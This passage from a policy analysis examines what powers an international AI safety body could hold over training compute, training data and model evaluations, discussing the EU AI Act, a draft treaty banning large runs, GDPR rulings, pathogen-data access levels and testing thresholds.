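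| Shipping | Construction of oil tankers and bulk carriers | Length of 150 metres | National authorities and classification societies; the IMO audits the societies' rules | Detailed design left to others | Nordic threats to withdraw |

Nuclear accounting depends on plutonium remaining somewhere after it is produced, so an inspector who arrives late at a plant can still weigh it and compare the result with the books. Computation leaves no such material to measure. At a data centre, the late inspector would find the same chips as before and perhaps no sign of what they calculated. The finished model can also be copied elsewhere without removing the original.

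Belfield replies that training itself is very physical. He expects that by 2030, if trends continue, the largest run could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips, which would be hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore monitor the run much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Their job might even be easier, since only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making the chips. This answers the objection for very large runs, but less so for smaller runs that improve an existing model. Belfield also accepts that his scheme would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made it unnecessary to concentrate so many chips and so much power in one place.

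The drug estimates are the hardest part to copy. A health ministry can use the number of operations and cancer patients to work out how much morphine its hospitals need. Nobody can calculate a country's legitimate need for frontier training this way, because it depends on what people will invent with the models, so any official estimate would amount to an industrial plan.

The chemical weapons definition also loses one of its two checks when applied to AI models. Inspectors can ask whether a stock of chemicals is too large for the use its owner claims, but a model has no quantity that could show the claim is false.

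Goals like the IMO's are more promising, since states could forbid certain dangerous abilities and let developers decide how to avoid them. But while naval architects can calculate how a steel hull will age and have many years of wrecks to learn from, AI developers have no comparable calculation for a model. A goal-based rule would therefore depend on evaluations, which are still unreliable.

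## Could a body limit training compute and nothing more?

A body could limit only the compute used in large training runs, but better algorithms would probably make the limit ineffective within a few years. The body would then have to lower the limit, which would affect smaller developers, or restrict the research behind the improvements. Either choice would involve it more deeply in AI development than its founders may have wanted.

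### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer performs about six operations per token for every parameter, meaning every adjustable number in the model. About two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. This gives a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act offer the formula C ≈ 6PD for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and the formula overstates their compute if P includes every parameter.

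Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^21, FLOP. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, training takes 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 12,000 times as much as for the smallest model.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. None of the three models above falls in the range that needs approval, so the table also includes one of the Commission's own examples.

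| Parameters and tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | AI Act | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | Below the presumption | No approval or monitoring |
| 600 million, 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Below the presumption | Approval and monitoring |
| 70 billion, 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the presumption | Prohibited |
| 400 billion, 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Prohibited |

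The 600-million-parameter model is smaller than the one above it but takes more than 20 times the compute because it trains on much more text.

The two sets of thresholds also have very different consequences. A developer above the AI Act's threshold can contest the classification, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can therefore correct cases that the threshold misclassifies. Under the draft treaty, a training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption.

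Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 4,000 of them would train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 37 days. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that slightly exceeded 10^25.

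### What else the draft treaty controls

Scher and colleagues add several other controls to their compute limit. One is a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty. In mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the 10^24 threshold, many of them free to download. Governments could not stop people from running these models, but they might stop anyone from improving them substantially.

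For runs that need approval, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model as it develops and can test the finished version. Its staff must log their access to the training data, and inspectors may not take any data away. If a government does not give them enough access, the body can refuse to approve the run.

The rules on chips apply much more widely. Within 120 days, each state must move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Each state must update its register of clusters every 90 days, and it needs the body's approval to move chips, even within its own borders.

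Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the compute thresholds. They calculate that a cluster of that size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run without the required approval, but a banned run would be impractical.

Monitoring begins in the chip factories. If the technical body cannot track a factory's AI chips, the factory must stop making them. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may also cap annual production of AI chips so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy the chips.

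The body may install cameras in the declared facilities, measure power use there and rerun some of the computations to check the operator's declarations. It may also slow the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster links than running a finished model does. If the body still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off.

The restrictions on research cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body classifies this research as "controlled", which states must monitor, or "prohibited", which they may not fund, publish or teach. Officials may interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted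 if it does not advance general capabilities.

The treaty also authorises members to act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, with sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A member that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

Many of these measures support the limit on training but do not themselves limit training. Chip registers and inspections are used for verification, and a body enforcing a compute limit could reasonably say it needs them. The cap on chip production is harder to describe that way, because it also reduces the chips available for running finished models. The restrictions on research apply to people who may never train a large model.

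### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If this continued, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 3 × 10^23 in a year, and 10^22 in a little over four years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train a model in about a week that is as capable as one from the largest run the treaty allows today. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

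Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of typical progress. Officials could prepare for a steady decline in the compute needed, but a leap like this might give them little warning. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that a compute limit would hardly affect it.

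The argument is sound as engineering, but some parts of the research ban have weaker legal support than others. A ban on training methods designed to evade the thresholds is a rule against circumvention, which the tobacco ruling would allow if it were necessary. A ban on designing more efficient chips is much harder to justify by that reasoning, because hospitals and banks would also use those chips to run the models they already have.

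### Moving the threshold instead

A body could leave research alone and revise the threshold as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that a panel of experts do this regularly. The panel would give models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold when one reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. The test results would not themselves trigger a pause, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. The proposal also calls for a large safety margin until testing improves. It would still control chips, including through production quotas, but its method of updating the threshold does not require a ban on research.

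*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends reviewing the AI Act's threshold twice a year. It also recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current 10^25 includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher threshold is meant to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as a regulator might examine properly. The 400-billion-parameter model in the table would then fall below it.

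The two proposals differ because their thresholds serve different purposes. A regulator that wants to study the leading models should raise its threshold as leading developers use more compute. A body that wants to keep every model below a certain capability level has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. States that adopted a threshold without agreeing on its purpose would soon disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

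Some of the pressure to change the European threshold also has little to do with safety. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission included a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But by April it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

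Supporters of a treaty that bans large training runs tend to understate a drawback of lowering its limit over time. The body would avoid regulating research only by regulating many more developers. If it lowered a limit of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of three each year, the ban would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. University laboratories and start-ups that had never needed permission would find their ordinary work illegal, and inspectors would have to look for far smaller clusters.

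Revision still seems the better choice for a treaty meant to last a few years, because it applies to training runs, which inspectors can monitor, and leaves people free to study algorithms. It is much less convincing for the halt Scher and colleagues have in mind, which could last decades. A panel that meets twice a year could also act too late if a new method made a dangerous model possible between meetings.

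### How well compute tracks capability

Compute is attractive to regulators because they can estimate it before a model exists. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. The relationship is weaker for average scores across many practical tasks, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for a safety body, which mostly needs to know about specific abilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

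The shift towards post-training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability, because a modest amount of post-training can greatly improve a particular ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. The AI Act counts this compute, but not the extra compute a finished model uses to answer a difficult question.

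Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model in the table generates 2 trillion tokens of private text to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes about 1.6 × 10^24. The European Commission counts both, including the compute for text that the developer generates and then discards. But it leaves out the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP that trained the larger model, so the small model's total is only about 1.7 × 10^24.

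The draft treaty would probably count even less compute. Writing the text changes no weights, so it is not training under the draft's definition, and the small model's total is 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer would need approval for the run, but it would be well below the threshold for the ban.

American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a measure of computing power can become outdated. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that in 1991 the controls applied to computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. The government raised the threshold repeatedly, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but this kind of control remained in force until 2006. The paper expects compute thresholds for AI to become too broad, because cheaper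 computing will push a growing number of harmless models over them, and too narrow, because better algorithms will let a growing number of dangerous models stay below them.

A rule based on an imperfect proxy can still be a good rule. The same article points out that a speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best measure available before a model is released. High compute use gives officials a good reason to examine a training run closely, but it is poor evidence that the run is dangerous.

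### Checking the figures

Governments currently have to rely largely on developers to report how much compute they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to verify these figures. He assessed 20 methods of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and concluded that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

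Some methods are available now. Cloud companies keep billing records of which chips their customers use and for how long. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, although researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Power use can reveal a large data centre but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

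A secure counter inside each chip would be much more useful to inspectors. H100s already count their operations, but those counters are for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread enough.

Until then, officials can compare evidence from several sources. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on parameters and one based on hardware, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false declaration. A model that performed unusually well for its reported compute would also deserve investigation. These checks work best on runs that officials know about. To find secret runs, a body would need informants, government intelligence or a register of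 chips, so it could hardly enforce a limit on training without also monitoring chips used for other purposes.

### Five rules on compute

The weakness of the proxy matters legally because a safety rule needs a real link to the hazard. If most runs above a threshold were harmless and many dangerous ones fell below it, the rule would mainly limit how much AI people could build. A court could then reasonably treat it as control of development, even if it were called a safety rule. No court has decided how accurate a proxy must be, but it makes sense to demand more accuracy when a mistake would do more harm. A ban on training should therefore need a more accurate proxy than a reporting requirement, since a developer wrongly forbidden to train loses its product rather than an afternoon spent filling in a form.

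A duty to notify is the easiest rule to defend under the four questions drawn from the court cases. The body learns which runs to examine, and developers remain free to build what they like. Even a crude threshold is linked closely enough to the danger to support a duty to notify. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice when the developer commits its chips, typically three to four weeks before training, and further reports when training ends and when the model is final. The treaty should still state the duty expressly, because judges have been reluctant to infer new obligations for states from a general purpose.

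A safety licence requires more of developers, but the threshold determines only who has to apply. Officials then decide based on the evidence about the particular run. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could show that it had protected the weights from theft and removed dangerous material from the data. The Euratom ruling supports this kind of licence if the body can set binding safety standards.

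A licence remains a safety measure only if the grounds for refusing it concern safety. The approval procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues does not limit the inspectors' reasons for refusing a run, so an American or Chinese inspector could refuse a safe one because it would help a competitor. A treaty could prevent this by listing the permitted grounds, all of them about danger, and requiring written reasons and a decision by a fixed date.

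A national quota would limit the total compute each country could use for training, which is much less closely tied to the danger of any particular model. With a quota of 10^26 FLOP, a country could train the 400-billion-parameter model once or the 1-billion-parameter model more than 16,000 times. The quota would allow either, though only the first would produce a model near the frontier. Dividing the quota among companies, universities and the army would also require each government to do industrial planning.

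A quota on chips would serve safety, because a country with few chips could not quickly build a dangerous model after leaving the treaty. The draft treaty caps chip production for this reason. But the cap would restrict every use of AI in order to prevent one. If states decide that this is worth doing, they should grant the power explicitly, because a body could not plausibly derive it from a mandate to make training safe.

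Allocating compute for economic fairness would fall outside the body's power because its purpose is not safety. Suppose the body reserved a fifth of the world's training compute for poorer countries. This might be just, and it might persuade more of them to join, but it would not make any training run safer. Any safety benefit from gaining members would be about as indirect as the link between advertising on ashtrays and trade. There may also be less need for a global body to allocate compute. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international oversight of companies that supply compute, but lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips.

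Rules that depend on the danger of a particular run are therefore safety regulation, while rules that decide how much compute each country or company deserves go further. Notification and a properly limited licence belong to the first group, and quotas and economic allocation to the second. A total ban is the hardest case because a single compute limit serves as a proxy for danger and also caps the size of the industry's products.

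A ban interferes less than a licence in one respect, because officials who apply the same limit to everyone cannot favour one company or one use of AI. That advantage shrinks if the body can grant exemptions, as the draft treaty allows for activities "deemed safe".

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. They chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious figure, slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025. A developer could reasonably object that the ban would stop the 70-billion-parameter model even though people have used models of similar scale without catastrophe.

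Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody can examine a model's abilities before it exists, and that finding out afterwards may be too late. If so, a licence offers false assurance, because officials must decide before the evidence they need is available. This is a serious argument for a ban, and states could accept it when they write a treaty. It is a much weaker basis for an implied power, because the tobacco ruling required more than an abstract risk, and the body would be using its own ignorance to justify the most restrictive rule available.

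A ban is easiest to defend as a safety measure if states write it into the treaty themselves and set the threshold just below the scale at which tests or incidents have revealed a dangerous ability. They would then be prohibiting a known hazard, though compute measures it only roughly. If they set the limit far lower to gain time for research or for society to adjust, they might have good reasons, but they would be deciding how fast AI should develop.

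## Could it set rules for training data?

An international body could ban certain dangerous data from frontier training more easily than it could cap compute, because the ban would target the hazard directly, while compute is only a proxy for it. It would have a weaker case for rules about who owns the data, and a still weaker one for rules meant to give developers better data.

Rules for training data mainly address hazardous content, unlawful origin or disclosure. Hazardous data, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread, could teach a model a dangerous ability. A developer would have to search its collection for such material and either remove it or use it only in a secure facility. Rules on unlawful origin cover personal information or copyrighted works that the developer had no right to use. The developer would have to trace where its data came from and check that the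 law allowed their use. Disclosure rules would require the developer to tell a regulator or the public what went into the model. The developer would need good records but might not have to change the data.

### Erasing a model to protect privacy

European privacy regulators already have considerable power over training, although their mandate does not mention AI. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data whatever the technology. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop the social network X from training its Grok models on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop. The next month the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, what should happen to a model if its developer had used personal data unlawfully.

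According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily limit the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may consider how much personal data the developer used, how serious the breach was, and whether retraining would fix the breach.

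The consequences for the model depend on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, and the same developer goes on using it, the regulator must decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses the model, the regulator will consider whether that company properly checked, for example, whether a court had already found a breach. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach does not affect its later operation. The developer must demonstrate that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data from the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

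The exception for anonymous models keeps privacy regulators within their mandate. They can still punish the unlawful training, but they cannot restrict an anonymous model merely because it is too powerful.

The EDPB's opinion is not itself an order to any developer, but national regulators must take "utmost account" of it and a binding decision may follow, as Jambert and De Cicco (2025) explain in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*. The EDPB's later and more practical draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), would have companies decide what they need before copying material from the web, avoid sites that clearly object, and filter out unnecessary personal data. These steps change how a developer builds its dataset, but each one protects the people whose data it contains.

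### Copyright and public summaries

The AI Act regulates origin and disclosure more directly. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The policy must include a way to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. The summary describes the main sources without listing every work. For instance, the Commission's template has large developers name the top 10% of web domains by the volume of material copied from them.

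The first part of the Digital Omnibus left both duties in force. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

A separate part of the package would change the GDPR, but it is not yet law. The EU's member governments agreed their position on 21 October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The governments want to state explicitly that a company may rely on its "legitimate interest" to use personal data for AI. At present, a company relying on this ground must identify a real and specific interest, show that it needs the data,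 and weigh its interest against people's rights.

European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* argues that a special clause for AI would settle part of this test in advance for a very wide range of activities. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* reports that the governments' text specifies that developing or running an AI system is not by itself a legitimate interest, which partly meets the objection. But the governments dropped the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object, leaving people with the GDPR's ordinary right.

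Existing privacy law treats AI like any other use of data and affects its development incidentally, whereas the Commission proposed this amendment partly to encourage AI development. The EU can pursue both privacy and AI development because its members have given it powers over both. A body with only a safety mandate could not relax a data rule simply to help its members' companies compete.

### Data about pathogens

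The most detailed proposal on hazardous data comes from biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might help a model design a dangerous pathogen.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs of use |
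| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening beforehand, in a secure research environment |

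The restrictions would apply only to new data, since much existing data is already public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, recommends keeping almost all other scientific data open and regularly reassessing the restrictions.

Experiments suggest that leaving data out of training can weaken a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues cite tests of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which is trained on genomes. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the model predicted poorly how mutations affect human viruses.

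But further training can restore some of the ability. After Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 on human viruses, it was better at predicting both unfamiliar viral sequences and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This supports the view that the data matter. It also means that leaving the data out of a model's training gives little protection once the weights are public and someone else has the data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before they reach developers.

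Frontier language models learn from text as well as biological measurements, so results from specialised models may not apply to them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. This reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without worsening their performance on other tasks, and the models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a filtered model with access to a search engine might be less safe than it appears.

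None of these experiments showed that filtering would prevent someone from making a pathogen, because they measured only prediction and knowledge, which are just part of what that requires. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that they based their levels on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. Some models already predict how well a virus will function from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, the strictest controls may not cover the data that matter most.

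*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection in its title. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone would have to do so quickly. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, 19 days before the WHO declared an international emergency, so an exemption that depended on such a declaration would have come too late.

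A rival approach puts controls on finished models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes screening a tool's users according to how risky the tool is. This would let scientists train models on whatever data they needed, but a body with authority only over training could not impose such screening.

### Which data rules need an international body?

States do not need to agree on every data rule. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to act together: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape a rule by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together.

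The comparison found strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations and oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and data provenance (records of where data came from). The think tank CFG suggests national rules as one option for the areas with weaker benefits. This seems right for privacy, since the EU already protects its residents against foreign developers without a treaty.

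But the nine areas do not include hazardous data, and the low result for privacy is weak evidence about pathogen data. A pandemic crosses borders, and a developer could download a dataset from any country that left it open. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues think their framework will work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules. The four factors also measure states' reasons for cooperating, not the powers of any existing body.

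### Safety rules and data policy

A ban on using level 4 data for frontier training outside a secure facility would do well on the four questions drawn from the court cases. Its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, at least some experimental evidence links the data to the hazard, and developers could still build nearly everything else. The body would still need the power to set binding standards for training.

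Controlling the same data at their source would be harder to justify, because the rule would apply to biologists who study viruses and may never train a model. If leaked data would defeat the ban on training, the body could defend some controls on laboratories as a way to prevent circumvention. But it would then be regulating biology, and states should grant that power expressly.

The body would also need to grant access carefully. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear rules, deadlines and independent appeals. They describe committees at the US National Institutes of Health that took months to consider requests for genetic data, and scientists who complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at research the committees disliked. Some secure research environments accept only projects in the public interest. That condition is reasonable for a national health service, but an international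 safety body that applied it would be choosing which research deserved to go ahead.

Most rules against training on unlawfully obtained data would not serve the body's safety purpose. A developer that trains on pirated novels may owe the novelists money, but the novels do not make the model more likely to cause a disaster. The body would also have to choose between national laws, because Japan allows much of the training on copyrighted works that owners in the EU can block by opting out. States could give the body a wider mandate over harms to individuals, but it would then no longer be a narrow safety body.

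Requiring developers to disclose information about their training data to the body is easy to defend if the body has to inspect training runs, because inspectors need to know what they are inspecting. Publishing the same information serves other aims, such as helping authors discover that a developer used their work. It could also reduce safety if developers had to reveal publicly where they found their most hazardous data.

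A general rule on data quality is harder still to fit within a safety mandate. Accurate and varied data usually make a better product, but they may also make a model more dangerous by making it more capable. Similarly, the ILO had authority to protect weavers but not to improve their cloth. A body could require accurate data where errors would cause a particular danger, but it would have to show the connection each time.

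A duty to share data for development would fall outside the mandate. Suppose the body required rich countries' hospitals to pool medical scans so that developers elsewhere could train diagnostic models. This might save many lives, but it would be a decision about which AI to build and who should benefit. A safety rule can still improve data incidentally. Bloomfield and colleagues expect their levels to encourage standard formats, which would help legitimate developers, much as vocational training for the ILO's workers would have raised output.

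### Inspecting a secret dataset

A developer's choice of training data is often a valuable secret. A competitor that learned which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and how it filtered them could copy much of its work without stealing the model. Governments are likely to insist on protecting such secrets. EU member governments, for example, included protection for trade secrets in their October position on data law, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

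Secure research environments let people inspect data without taking them. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a system for studying English health records, send their code to the data and receive only results that someone has checked. Inspectors could likewise search for pathogen data on the developer's machines and leave with a list of matches. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already forbids inspectors from taking data away. The GDPR provides another reason for inspecting data in place, because it restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as to foreign countries.

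A search can show only that the dataset on those machines is clean, and the developer might have trained on another one. To check, inspectors could have the developer record a digital fingerprint of the data used at each step, then rerun a random sample of steps and see whether the weights change as recorded. This works well only if the deception is large. If the developer used hidden data in k steps and inspectors rerun a fraction f of all steps, the chance of missing all k is about (1 − f)^k. With 1% of steps rerun, inspectors would miss hidden data in 100 steps about 37% of the time, and in 10 steps about 90% of the time, even if they could reproduce each step perfectly. They would also need to test whether the finished model had abilities that its declared data could not explain.

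## Could it prescribe how models are evaluated?

An international body with a safety mandate could probably set a common method for testing frontier models and, if it had the power to make binding standards, require developers to use it. A power to stop training when a test result crosses a set threshold would work much like a power to license production, so states would have to write it into the treaty. But the two powers are hard to separate, because a small change in the testing method can change whether a model crosses the threshold.

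### From a test to a legal trigger

Suppose a treaty requires states to stop training any model that can break into computer systems without human help. Nobody can apply that rule until testers have defined a numerical threshold for that ability.

Evaluators begin by choosing tasks, perhaps 100 programs that each contain a security flaw for the model to find and exploit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and to explain why their tasks represent it. A model's success at exploiting flaws in old shopping websites, for instance, may show little about whether it could attack a power grid.

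Next, the testers decide whether the model may run code, how long it may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. Adjusting such settings to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and testers who do it badly may miss some of those abilities. The network advises testers to try out settings on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they do not tailor the setup to the questions they report on.

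Testers then score the results. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, but for open-ended answers testers often use another language model as the grader and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. They must also decide how many attempts to count. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% for one attempt and 65% for ten. With a legal limit of 50%, the model would be lawful if testers counted one attempt but unlawful if they counted ten. Ten attempts may be the better choice here, since a criminal can keep trying.

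The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. This requires a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, which cannot be determined by measurement. The network's guidance covers the earlier steps in detail but excludes the interpretation of results.

### Four kinds of rule

A common measurement method interferes least with production because it specifies how to test a model without requiring anyone to run a test. A result from Tokyo then means the same as one from London.

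A duty to test goes further, because the developer must spend time and money on testing and report the results. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models would make such testing mandatory before deployment. Testing during training need not delay the run, since the developer can save a copy of the partly trained model for the testers and continue training.

Giving outside evaluators access to a model can expose the developer's secrets about how it was built, even though the developer still decides what to build. With "black-box" access, evaluators use the model as a customer would, while "white-box" access can let them examine its weights and even train it further.

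A duty to stop training when a test result crosses a set line takes part of the decision about whether to continue away from the developer. The developer may keep making its product only while the results satisfy someone else, so its permission to continue is renewed or refused at each test during the run.

How closely this resembles a licence depends on who bears the burden of proof. The rule is effectively a licence if the developer must show that a model is safe before continuing, but it is more like an order to shut down a faulty machine if officials must show that the model is dangerous before they can stop it.

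### Testing duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and developers must document the work. The Act does not list the tests or set a maximum score.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the EU AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other means. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the test), external validity (it holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain it again). The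 Code also expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators in many cases.

The Code contains a kind of stopping rule. Signatories define levels of risk in advance and promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether the model exceeds it. An international body that took over both tasks would play a quite different role, even if it copied the Code's wording.

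### A treaty run by institutes

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold as a first filter, then evaluate the models above it during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a given level. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and the United States and China would have to be members.

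The proposal is not quite consistent about who could stop a training run. Its abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, but under its recommendations the institutes identify an unacceptable risk and states ensure that development pauses. The second version respects the usual practice of letting governments regulate their own companies, but it does not much reduce the institutes' power, because if states must act whenever the institutes find such a risk, the institutes are in effect deciding whether development pauses.

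The institutes would also have to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute thinks evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A strict reading of their treaty could therefore stop every run it covers. To license any run, the treaty would have to allow some uncertainty, and states would need to specify how much.

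The opposite approach has its own difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model's help. Such a trial would be a much firmer basis for a stop order than a quiz, but it might take longer than the training run.

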